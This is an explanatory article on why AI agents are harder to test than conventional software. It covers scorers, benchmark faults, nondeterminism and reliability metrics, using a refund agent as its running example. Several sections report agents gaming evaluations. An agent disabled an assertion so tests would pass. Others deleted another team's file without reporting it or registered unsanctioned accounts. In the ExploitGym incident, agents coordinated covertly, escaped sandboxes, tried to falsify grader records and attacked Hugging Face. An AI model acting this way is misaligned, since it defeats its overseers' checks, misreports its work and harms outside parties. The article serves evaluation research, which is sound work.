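# Why testing AI agents is harder than testing conventional software: tool access, realistic environments and containment

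## What a test of an agent consists of, and what software testing assumes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and keeps choosing until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, research questions and answer customers. Before they hand over that work, they need to find out how the agent will behave.

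Methods for testing conventional software only partly suit agents. An agent's correct behaviour is hard to specify, and the same agent may act differently on two tries at the same task. A realistic test also needs working tools, and the agent can use them to affect systems outside the test. This happened several times in 2026. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers during one security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, considered this unsanctioned.

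### A refund function and a refund agent

Suppose a shop's software includes a function that issues refunds. To test it, a programmer calls the function with a fixed input, order number 1042 and an amount of $40, and specifies that it should return "approved" and record one refund of $40. The programmer replaces the real customer database with a mock, a stand-in with prepared answers, which reports that order 1042 exists and cost $40. The test compares the actual result with the expected one and prints "pass" or "fail" within a few milliseconds. The verdict is the same every time the test runs. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is correct, and here it is a line or two of code.

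Now suppose the shop gives its refund requests to an agent. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The agent has a customer database, a payment tool and an email account, and nobody has scripted which it should use first.

A run is one attempt at this task, from first instruction to end. It begins in the harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness sends the model the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot query the database itself. Instead, it writes a request to look up the customer, and the harness reads the request, queries the database and returns the result as text. The result shows a $40 order delivered nine days ago. The model requests a payment of $40, then requests an email to the customer,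 then writes a closing message, and the harness ends the run.

The environment is everything the tools can read or change during the run, including the customer records, the payment ledger and the mailbox. In a test these are usually copies, and a second language model often plays the customer. The copies sit inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the effects of whatever runs in it. The harness keeps a transcript of the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Afterwards a scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, acts as the oracle.

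*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketches almost exactly this test. One check inspects the final state of the environment, where the support ticket should read "resolved" and the refund "processed". Another goes through the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A third limits the conversation to ten turns. Finally, a language model grades the agent's manner against a rubric, including whether it showed empathy and explained the decision clearly. These four checks replace the single comparison used in a conventional software test, and people could still disagree about what should count as a pass.

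The test checks the state because an agent's report of its work is poor evidence that the work took place. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, where the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Our refund agent could likewise send an email confirming a refund that was never issued.

A score also reflects the model and the harness together. Harnesses can be very large. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. The paper also cites work in which developers improved an agent substantially by changing only the harness. If the shop replaces either the model or the harness, it has a new agent to test.

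### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A shop might want to know whether its agent can handle a difficult refund, such as one for an order paid for partly by gift card and partly in instalments. This needs a capability evaluation, which tests what the agent can do when it tries. The shop might also want to know what the agent does when a customer insists on a refund that falls outside the policy but that the payment tool would allow. The agent can issue the refund or decline it, and a propensity evaluation measures which it tends to do.

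*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from philosophers a definition in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An agent that fails a test may therefore lack the skill, but it may also have had muddled instructions, or the model may have refused. Testers who want to find the upper limit of a dangerous skill often switch off the misuse safeguards, meaning the refusal training, classifiers and account controls with which a developer tries to stop people using a model for harm. With those left on, a refusal would look like an inability, and someone determined enough might later find a way around them. The drawback is that the agent under test lacks some of the restraints of the product that customers get.

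Propensities depend more on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties them to the conditions of deployment. According to the paper, a company whose agents deal with other organisations' agents can simulate every party to an exchange only if it knows them all. In an open environment, new counterparties keep appearing and results from old data go stale, so the company has to fall back on measuring capability.

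Even so, measuring capability alone leaves out propensities, which also affect results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new benchmarks for four of them, including risk aversion and the habit of making confident claims about subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. One of the four was a preference for red over blue, which has little to do with misusing a payment tool, but the general point seems sound. Two equally skilled refund agents could cost a shop quite different amounts. A dangerous capability also does not imply a bad tendency. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which makes it dangerous without being misaligned.

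Many capability evaluations in computer security are capture-the-flag tasks, a format taken from hacking competitions. The agent must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, the flag, which the scorer compares with the correct one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the tests at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that these tasks are easy to grade automatically and that public competitions record how long people took, which gives a human baseline. It also points out that competitors often publish their solutions, so the answers to public tasks are effectively already online. The institute commissioned its own tasks before it began adapting public ones.

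A cyber range is larger, a practice network of several machines in which an attacker may have to work from one to the next. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentCyberRange* that public benchmarks mostly capture isolated skills such as flag-hunting, and that researchers have had little access to open, reproducible ranges with many hosts. In both formats the scoring can be far simpler than for the refund agent, but the tools are riskier because the tester gives an agent the means to attack computers and tells it to do so.

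### Five assumptions

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) names five mismatches between agents and what classical testing assumes: determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and timing.

Determinacy is the assumption that a repeated test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. The refund agent may open the order on Monday but ask for a photograph of the kettle on Tuesday, because the model chooses its words partly at random and a tool may be unavailable. Testers therefore have to specify how much variation they will accept.

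Decomposition means testing the parts and a limited set of connections between them, then inferring how the whole will behave. The refund agent's database lookup, payment tool and email could each pass every test, and the agent could still pay a refund before checking who is asking for it.

A program can check a specification such as "refund $40 on order 1042." "Pass difficult cases to a human when appropriate" is also reasonable, but it is incomplete, and what satisfies it depends on the case.

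The environment in a classical software test stays fixed because the tester built it. A deployed agent has to deal with customers who change their story, records that staff are editing at the same time, and payment services that go down.

Classical testing assumes that engineers can establish correctness before release. But when an agent passes a test, the result may mean little a few months later, because the agent may have accumulated memories, its developer may have updated the model, or the shop's procedures may have changed.

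Mirto and colleagues synthesized this list themselves, and they acknowledge that its account of classical testing is simplified. They also present a mapping study, which classifies and counts the papers in a field. It contains no measurements of agents. They selected 262 papers that first appeared between January 2019 and March 2026 from 4,767 records in five databases and 49 candidates found by other routes. A single reviewer did all the screening, and nobody appraised the quality of the studies. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 papers and agreed with the first on the main subject of 226.

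The largest group, 105 papers, is mainly about how an agent behaves within a task, including which actions it takes, which tools it picks and how it recovers. Only 14 papers are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, the last of the five mismatches. The systems worked in simulated environments in 175 papers and in real ones in 54. These counts depend partly on where the team searched. Without the papers found only through the engineering index IEEE Xplore, the group on regulation shrinks from 35 papers to 6 and the group on time from 14 to 6. A small count also does not show that the methods are weak. Still, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, found a similar pattern. Testing had the largest share of the contributions it coded, and controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from sustained operation was scarcer.

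Some conventional programs broke the assumption of determinacy long before language models. Concurrent programs do several things at once, and their results can depend on which finishes first. Distributed programs run across machines that lag and fail. Randomised programs draw random numbers on purpose. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares agent tests to flaky tests. Mirto and colleagues also acknowledge that nondeterminism is not new, and add that engineers who validate software for vehicles and industrial plant already deal with most of the environment problem.

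Mirto and colleagues describe three problems that they regard as new with agents, or at least much worse than in older software. The first is that an agent's choices are so open that nobody can list the acceptable runs in advance. Concurrent threads can also interleave in an astronomical number of ways, but their programmer can usually write down the correct final account balance, whereas the correct outcome for a refund agent may itself be in dispute. The second is that an agent works from instructions and tool descriptions in plain language, which serve as contracts even though nobody has specified them formally, and their meaning can shift without any error message. The third is that an agent's memory changes as it works, so its behaviour depends on its history. The gap between agents and older software is therefore partly one of degree, but knowing how to handle flaky tests is not enough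 to work out what the refund agent should do.

### What carries over

Much of any agent is ordinary code that ordinary tests can check. The shop can test its payment tool the same way it tested the refund function. It can also mock the model, give the harness a fixed reply and check what the harness does with it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes this technique, which makes runs reproducible but doesn't show what the real model would have replied.

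Developers have left much of this ordinary work undone. Xiong and colleagues examined ten widely used agents, focusing on the harness code that parses the model's replies and dispatches tool calls. The agents' existing tests ran 44% of the lines in that code on average. Coverage ranged from 5% in one research agent to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code, so high coverage is possible. The team also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them, and the tests caught about a third. A test generator that the team built for harnesses found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

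In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined a wider sample of 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 137. Only 8 had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The study records only what the repositories contain, so it cannot show whether the tests are any good. But Dai and colleagues remark that many agent failures still begin as ordinary software bugs, such as a misread tool argument.

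Fault injection, in which the tester breaks something on purpose and watches what follows, can also be used on agents. Netflix applied it to its live systems under the name chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents. For the refund agent, the obvious fault is a payment that goes through while its confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $80. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, created interruptions of this type with alerts and support tickets in place of payments. In 200 trials in which a crash preceded a repeated request, the simpler set-ups carried out the action twice in 117. The full set of safeguards, including a permanent identifier by which the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut that to zero. When Xu left out the step that checks with the receiving system after a crash, no action happened twice, but in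 all 100 of the relevant trials the software could not establish whether the action had happened at all. The fully protected version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the least protected one. Xu had recorded the model's replies beforehand, so the trials tested the harnesses and not a model's judgement under pressure.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on live models. They modelled faults on public bug reports and inserted them between the agents and their tools across 25 tasks. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still reached an end, so the agents were typically finishing the job but doing it badly, which a test that only looks for crashes would miss. The larger of the two models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller. Both were open-weight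 models, which anyone can download, and neither was near the 2026 frontier. The faults were also harsher than those in ordinary use, because people tend to report problems that persist. The researchers therefore call the mix a stress profile, and the 60% drop should not be read as a forecast of how much performance a shop would lose.

Results like these are harder to interpret for an agent than for a conventional program, because what the agent can find out after the fault depends on what it does next. One refund agent may happen to reopen the customer's record and see the true balance, while another never does. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same way even though the agents had different information. A good outcome might therefore be the result of sound recovery or a lucky lookup.

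Some older techniques suit agents fairly well because they don't require an exact expected output. In property-based testing, the tester states a condition that must hold in every run, for instance that a refund never exceeds the price paid. Metamorphic testing compares related runs. If a customer rewords her complaint without changing the facts, for example, the refund should stay the same. Huo and colleagues see both techniques as foundations for agent testing, though they know of no framework that covers models, tools, memory and outside services together.

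Regression suites, the collections of old tests that programmers rerun after every change, also work for agents with modest changes. Anthropic advises starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails and, once it passes them reliably, moving them into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Running hundreds of long tasks after every change of wording gets expensive, and one way to reduce the expense is to run only a subset. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing that subset, many of them adapted from conventional regression testing, on ten agent benchmarks. With a fifth of the tasks, a method called category partition, which sorts possible inputs into classes and draws on each, estimated the success rate with the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. No method was best at both estimating that rate and exposing failures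 early.

A failed test in such a suite needs more investigation than a failed test of the refund function. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that the failure may come from a broken harness or an ambiguous task, with no change in the agent's abilities. Anthropic describes one such problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the scorer checks only one location, an agent can write a good script and still fail.

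## How to decide whether an agent passed

When an agent fails a test because it saved a good script in the wrong place, the tester faces the test oracle problem, the difficulty of judging correctness. Testers of conventional software face this problem too, but it is worse for agents. Huo and colleagues explain that an agent usually has a range of acceptable results rather than a single correct one, and that what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead might need different answers to the same question. The refund agent's scorer has to accept every reasonable way of handling the cracked kettle but fail any run that pays the wrong person.

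A scorer should also catch actions that nobody thought to forbid. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep generated files for reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A scorer that measured only free space would have passed it.

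People leave such rules out because they seem too obvious to write down. Benchmark designers do the same. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that benchmarks' reference programs tend to be more complete than their instructions, which often leave assumptions unstated. Researchers have paid little attention to establishing what an agent should do, and within what limits. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, this work had the smallest share of contributions of any stage of development.

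### One refund, scored three ways

Suppose the run with the $40 kettle ends with a message telling the customer that her money is on its way. A scorer that checks only the final message passes the run, even if the payment tool returned an error and the agent ignored it.

A scorer that inspects the final state of the database would catch that error, because the ledger would contain no refund. But even if the ledger shows one refund of $40 on order 1042 and the ticket is marked "resolved", the agent might have opened twenty other customers' records before it found the right one. A state check would miss this, because reading a record doesn't change it. It would also miss changes to data it wasn't set up to compare, such as a new delivery address on someone else's account.

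The whole transcript would reveal the twenty records, but it contains only what the tools returned. If the payment tool returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the payment overnight, the transcript will look like a perfect run even though the customer never received the money. Someone has to check the ledger the next day to find this out.

A tester can combine all three, but then has three scorers that can each be wrong.

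### What scorers cost and how they err

| Scorer | What it covers | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Chosen parts of the environment after the run | Cheap to run, but each task needs its own | Rejects valid results in an unexpected form; misses side effects elsewhere |
| Unit tests | How the agent's code behaves on chosen inputs | Cheap to run, and often already written | Pass code that fits only the tests; reject good code over details the task never mentioned |
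| Model grader | Any text it receives, up to the whole transcript | A charge for every run, high for long transcripts | Varies from model to model; may accept the agent's own account of events |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | Hours of skilled work | Misses rare events if reviewers only sample |

Unit tests check single pieces of code, as the test of the refund function did. Code can pass them without solving the problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that was triggering an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition doesn't hold. The model disabled the assertion, and the tests then passed although the cause of the bug was still there. CAISI found that o4-mini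 passed five of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests in ways like this.

Model graders do well on narrow questions. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had two models decide whether an agent had broken into a program through the flaw it had been assigned. On 58 runs that human experts had labelled, one grader agreed with the experts every time, and the other agreed on 56 and wrongly gave the agent credit on the remaining two. Broader questions produce more disagreement. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether and why an agent had failed, and the models differed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs.

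CAISI had a similar experience when it used models to search transcripts for cheating. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models flagged many legitimate solutions as suspicious until they were given the intended solution. So a model grader can apply a standard of correctness fairly reliably, but somebody still has to supply it.

Human reviewers can check transcripts themselves, but slowly. CAISI considers reading every transcript prohibitively time-consuming, and warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still manually review transcripts for all of the capability evaluations it publishes, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

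### How often the verdict is wrong

Dong and colleagues had models and people recheck 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs through the screen. Of the verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%). In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the scorer had rejected it. In the other seven, the task was impossible.

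The errors depended on the type of scorer. On WebArena, where scorers check the agent's answer and the state of the web page, five of 23 failures were undeserved, including one where the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, the state checks rejected valid solutions in eight of 57 cases. On WorkArena, which compares specific fields in business records, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24. AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, had a different problem, as five of its 23 tasks had broken because of obstacles such as dead search engines and tests that block bots. The samples are small and contain only recorded failures, so the study could not find undeserved passes.

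*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which an AI agent checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported issues serious enough to make the task unsolvable in 25.7% of them. The share was 20.6% for tasks involving agents and tools, 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where the grading is often more complicated.

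These figures are estimates, because the auditor makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed task faults that the researchers broke down into 21 issues, and the auditor fully identified 14 of them. When the researchers checked 11 of its other findings by hand, eight held up under a strict standard. The faults are still common enough to affect results. Removing the tasks with issues raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how the models ranked. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its internal evaluations, and the auditor flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples of unreliable grading.

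*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examined 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that needed revision. Some had mundane faults, such as the reference solution or the agents' attempts hitting the task's own limit on memory or disk space. The paper argues that benchmarks need continuous maintenance, as software does.

### When the agent works on the scorer

In most of these cases, the scorer or the task was wrong before the agent started. An agent can also cause a wrong verdict by acting on the test. Reward hacking means earning a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

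The refund function cannot do this, because no part of it searches for weaknesses in the test. A programmer could write code that detects a test and behaves differently, but the programmer would have to find the weakness first. An agent can do this without anyone planning it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and then give them a goal and tools flexible enough to reach it in many ways. If a flaw in the scorer is easier to find than a solution, training may reward exploiting it.

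OpenAI describes one of its training runs in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it into its submission and received full credit, so the training reinforced this behavior.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, sorts the cheating that CAISI found in its logs into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a capture-the-flag task. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, some tasks required agents to use a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding, and some agents overloaded the server instead. On public benchmarks, agents cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs on the security benchmark Cybench and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 4.8%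 on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes the server tasks. These figures are lower bounds and come from models of 2025 and earlier. CAISI saw many more attempts that failed.

AISI counted attempts to cheat in its 2026 security evaluations and found that all five models it examined tried in some runs, without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI's definition covers any action outside the task's scope or against its rules in pursuit of a shortcut, so its rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

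Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for the action in question in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but an evaluator can't rule out cheating it may have missed.

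Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which is why the deleted cache file counted.

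The average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. These are quite different risks for a shop choosing a refund agent. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes its verdicts harder for outsiders to check.

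### ExploitGym and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test with impossible tasks and an uncertain scorer led to a real break-in. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the vulnerability. It has to turn that input into a working attack and retrieve a flag it could not otherwise reach.

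The benchmark's published design requires an agent to capture the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. Agents often get in through a different flaw, so a model grader checks which one they used. Counting only captures through the assigned flaw lowers the scores considerably. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 120 of them as intended, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 of them as intended.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task, because writing them is extremely difficult, and they acknowledge that some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. One benefit is that agents can't look up answers that don't exist. OpenAI later found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, across many attempts. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible. These figures need not conflict,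 because an unsolved task may merely be hard, and an agent may still get the flag by another route when the assigned one is impossible.

OpenAI gave these tasks to tens of thousands of agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there. Some agents found a way out of their sandboxes, and about 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

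OpenAI's technical report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to find solutions online.

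The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to go through their transcripts and fail any run that had not used the assigned vulnerability. They spent much of their joint effort trying to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, including by trying to alter the records they thought the grader would read. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the grader they expected, so any of the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

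The outside account of motive seems better supported. It rests on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning. Its weakness is that three people with six days on site could not read all this material, so they delegated most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They caught these agents making errors and often found them uncritically adopting the point of view of the agent under review. The two accounts also overlap. OpenAI reports that agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, and the search for Hugging Face passwords and keys began when one agent sought a restricted dataset of earlier runs on a similar benchmark.

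The disagreement affects which fix would work. If the agents wanted an answer key, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping answers out of reach. That would do little about agents that already have the flag and expect a grader to reject it. Their behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer, and a tester who checks only the scorer's code would overlook those beliefs.

### Shortcuts that users want

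Some of this behaviour may not deserve to be called cheating, because people often want an agent to find a quicker way. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be the desired behaviour, which makes the boundary difficult to draw in training. Wang, Schiller and colleagues fail an agent that breaks in through a flaw other than the intended one, but they still regard its success as an important sign of capability. The choice of flaw would matter little to a company under attack.

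An unexpected route isn't bad in itself. An agent handling a refund for a cracked kettle might notice that the maker replaces cracked ones the same day and offer the customer that choice, which would probably please the shop. It might instead mark the ticket "resolved" without paying anyone, which the shop wouldn't want. Either could earn a passing score in a way the designers never considered. To tell them apart, a scorer needs to know what the customer is owed and what the agent may do to provide it. Someone therefore has to write down the task's scope, meaning the systems and actions that the tester has authorised.

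CAISI found that its own instructions for CVE-Bench did not match the rules it meant to enforce. They told agents to use only the information and files provided, but CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. They also state that an agent will fail if it reaches the required result without using the assigned vulnerability. CAISI advises testers to state all the rules they mean to enforce, and only those. The clearer rules also led to fewer false alarms from the models that reviewed transcripts.

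Agents sometimes break rules even when the rules are clear. The instructions for ExploitGym told the agents to use only the assigned vulnerability and said that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents discussed this constraint at length and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

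Instructions can still make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product, which encourage it to stay within bounds. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, the drop can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

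CAISI therefore recommends enforcing the rules as well as stating them. Testers can stop agents from editing the files used in scoring, and can add checks the agents don't know about. If agents often break the rules, a model grader can review every transcript and fail the runs with violations. Such a review would not have removed the motive behind the Hugging Face attack, because the agents there already expected one.

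Checking that a task is solvable deals with the motive more directly. Testers usually do this by running a reference solution through the scorer before giving the task to any agent. This check would probably have caught the configuration error that made one of AISI's security tasks impossible. The agent in that test ran code on an outside service while trying to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Some of Anthropic's security tests in 2026 also contained impossible tasks.

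The hardest tasks may have no reference solution. Testers could then give credit to an agent that stops and explains why it thinks the task is impossible, though they would need a way to judge the explanation. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently ended their runs early after concluding that the vulnerability was not exploitable. They may well have been right in some cases, but the benchmark counted all of these runs as failures.

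## Why one passing run shows little

Suppose the shop has a scorer it trusts, and the refund agent passes the test with the cracked kettle. The shop now knows that the agent can handle this request, but has learned little about how often it will. An agent that passes only one run in twenty could have produced the same result.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers score an agent from one attempt at each task. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two settings for randomness, and repeated every set-up ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Although nothing changed between repetitions, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was at least 2.2 percentage points in every set-up and reached 6.0 in one. A gain of two or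 three points measured from a single attempt at each task may therefore be due to chance.

### Why the same test gives different results

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it calculates how probable every candidate is, then draws one at random. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates all its random draws, can make a conventional program's results repeatable, but not an agent's. An agent's results can vary even when testers set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token.

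One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. As the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a language model provider's server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The probabilities for the refund agent's next word therefore depend slightly on how busy the provider is.

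Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses matched. The new calculations were slower, and a separate workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Setting a seed alone would not have helped, because a seed fixes the random draws but not the small shifts in the probabilities that batch size causes.

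A small difference between runs may be harmless in a chat, but an agent builds on what it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a popular web framework. The agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

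The environment varies too, through tool failures, timing and changing data. The machine that hosts the sandbox also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources, which is often more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. Tasks can also drift out of date. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired its faulty tasks, the largest gains in pass rates came from fixing problems that included drift.

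With enough effort, a tester could remove this variation by recording every tool's replies and running the model on a private server. This helps explain why a particular run failed, but it repeats only one of many possible runs, and the agent's customers will encounter others.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Since the variation will be there in deployment, testers try to measure it. Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds in one run at a given task, and suppose it makes k independent attempts. The probability that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. Researchers call this pass^k:

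pass^k = p^k

The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one success, which is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8).

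Which figure matters depends on the use. Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for eight versions of a bug fix and keeps one that works, or an attacker who needs to break in only once. It measures whether the agent can reach a solution, on the assumption that somebody can recognise a success and that failed attempts do no harm. Pass^k suits a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't make eight payments and keep the best one. It gives the chance that eight customers all get the correct refund.

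Testers have to estimate p. If the refund agent passes nine runs out of ten, putting 0.9 into the formula gives a pass^8 of 43%, but this method overestimates it on average. Bjarnason and colleagues instead consider every group of k runs among those recorded and calculate the share in which every run passed. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and nine of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the corresponding calculation for pass@k. These estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be far off. The gap between 20% and 43% mainly suggests that ten runs are too few to reliably estimate the chance of eight passes in a row.

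The formulas also apply to one task at a time, and using them on a benchmark's average score can give very inaccurate estimates. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. Raising that rate to the twentieth power predicts that the agent would succeed in all 20 runs on 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. The prediction was far too low because the agent nearly always succeeded on many tasks and nearly always failed on others.

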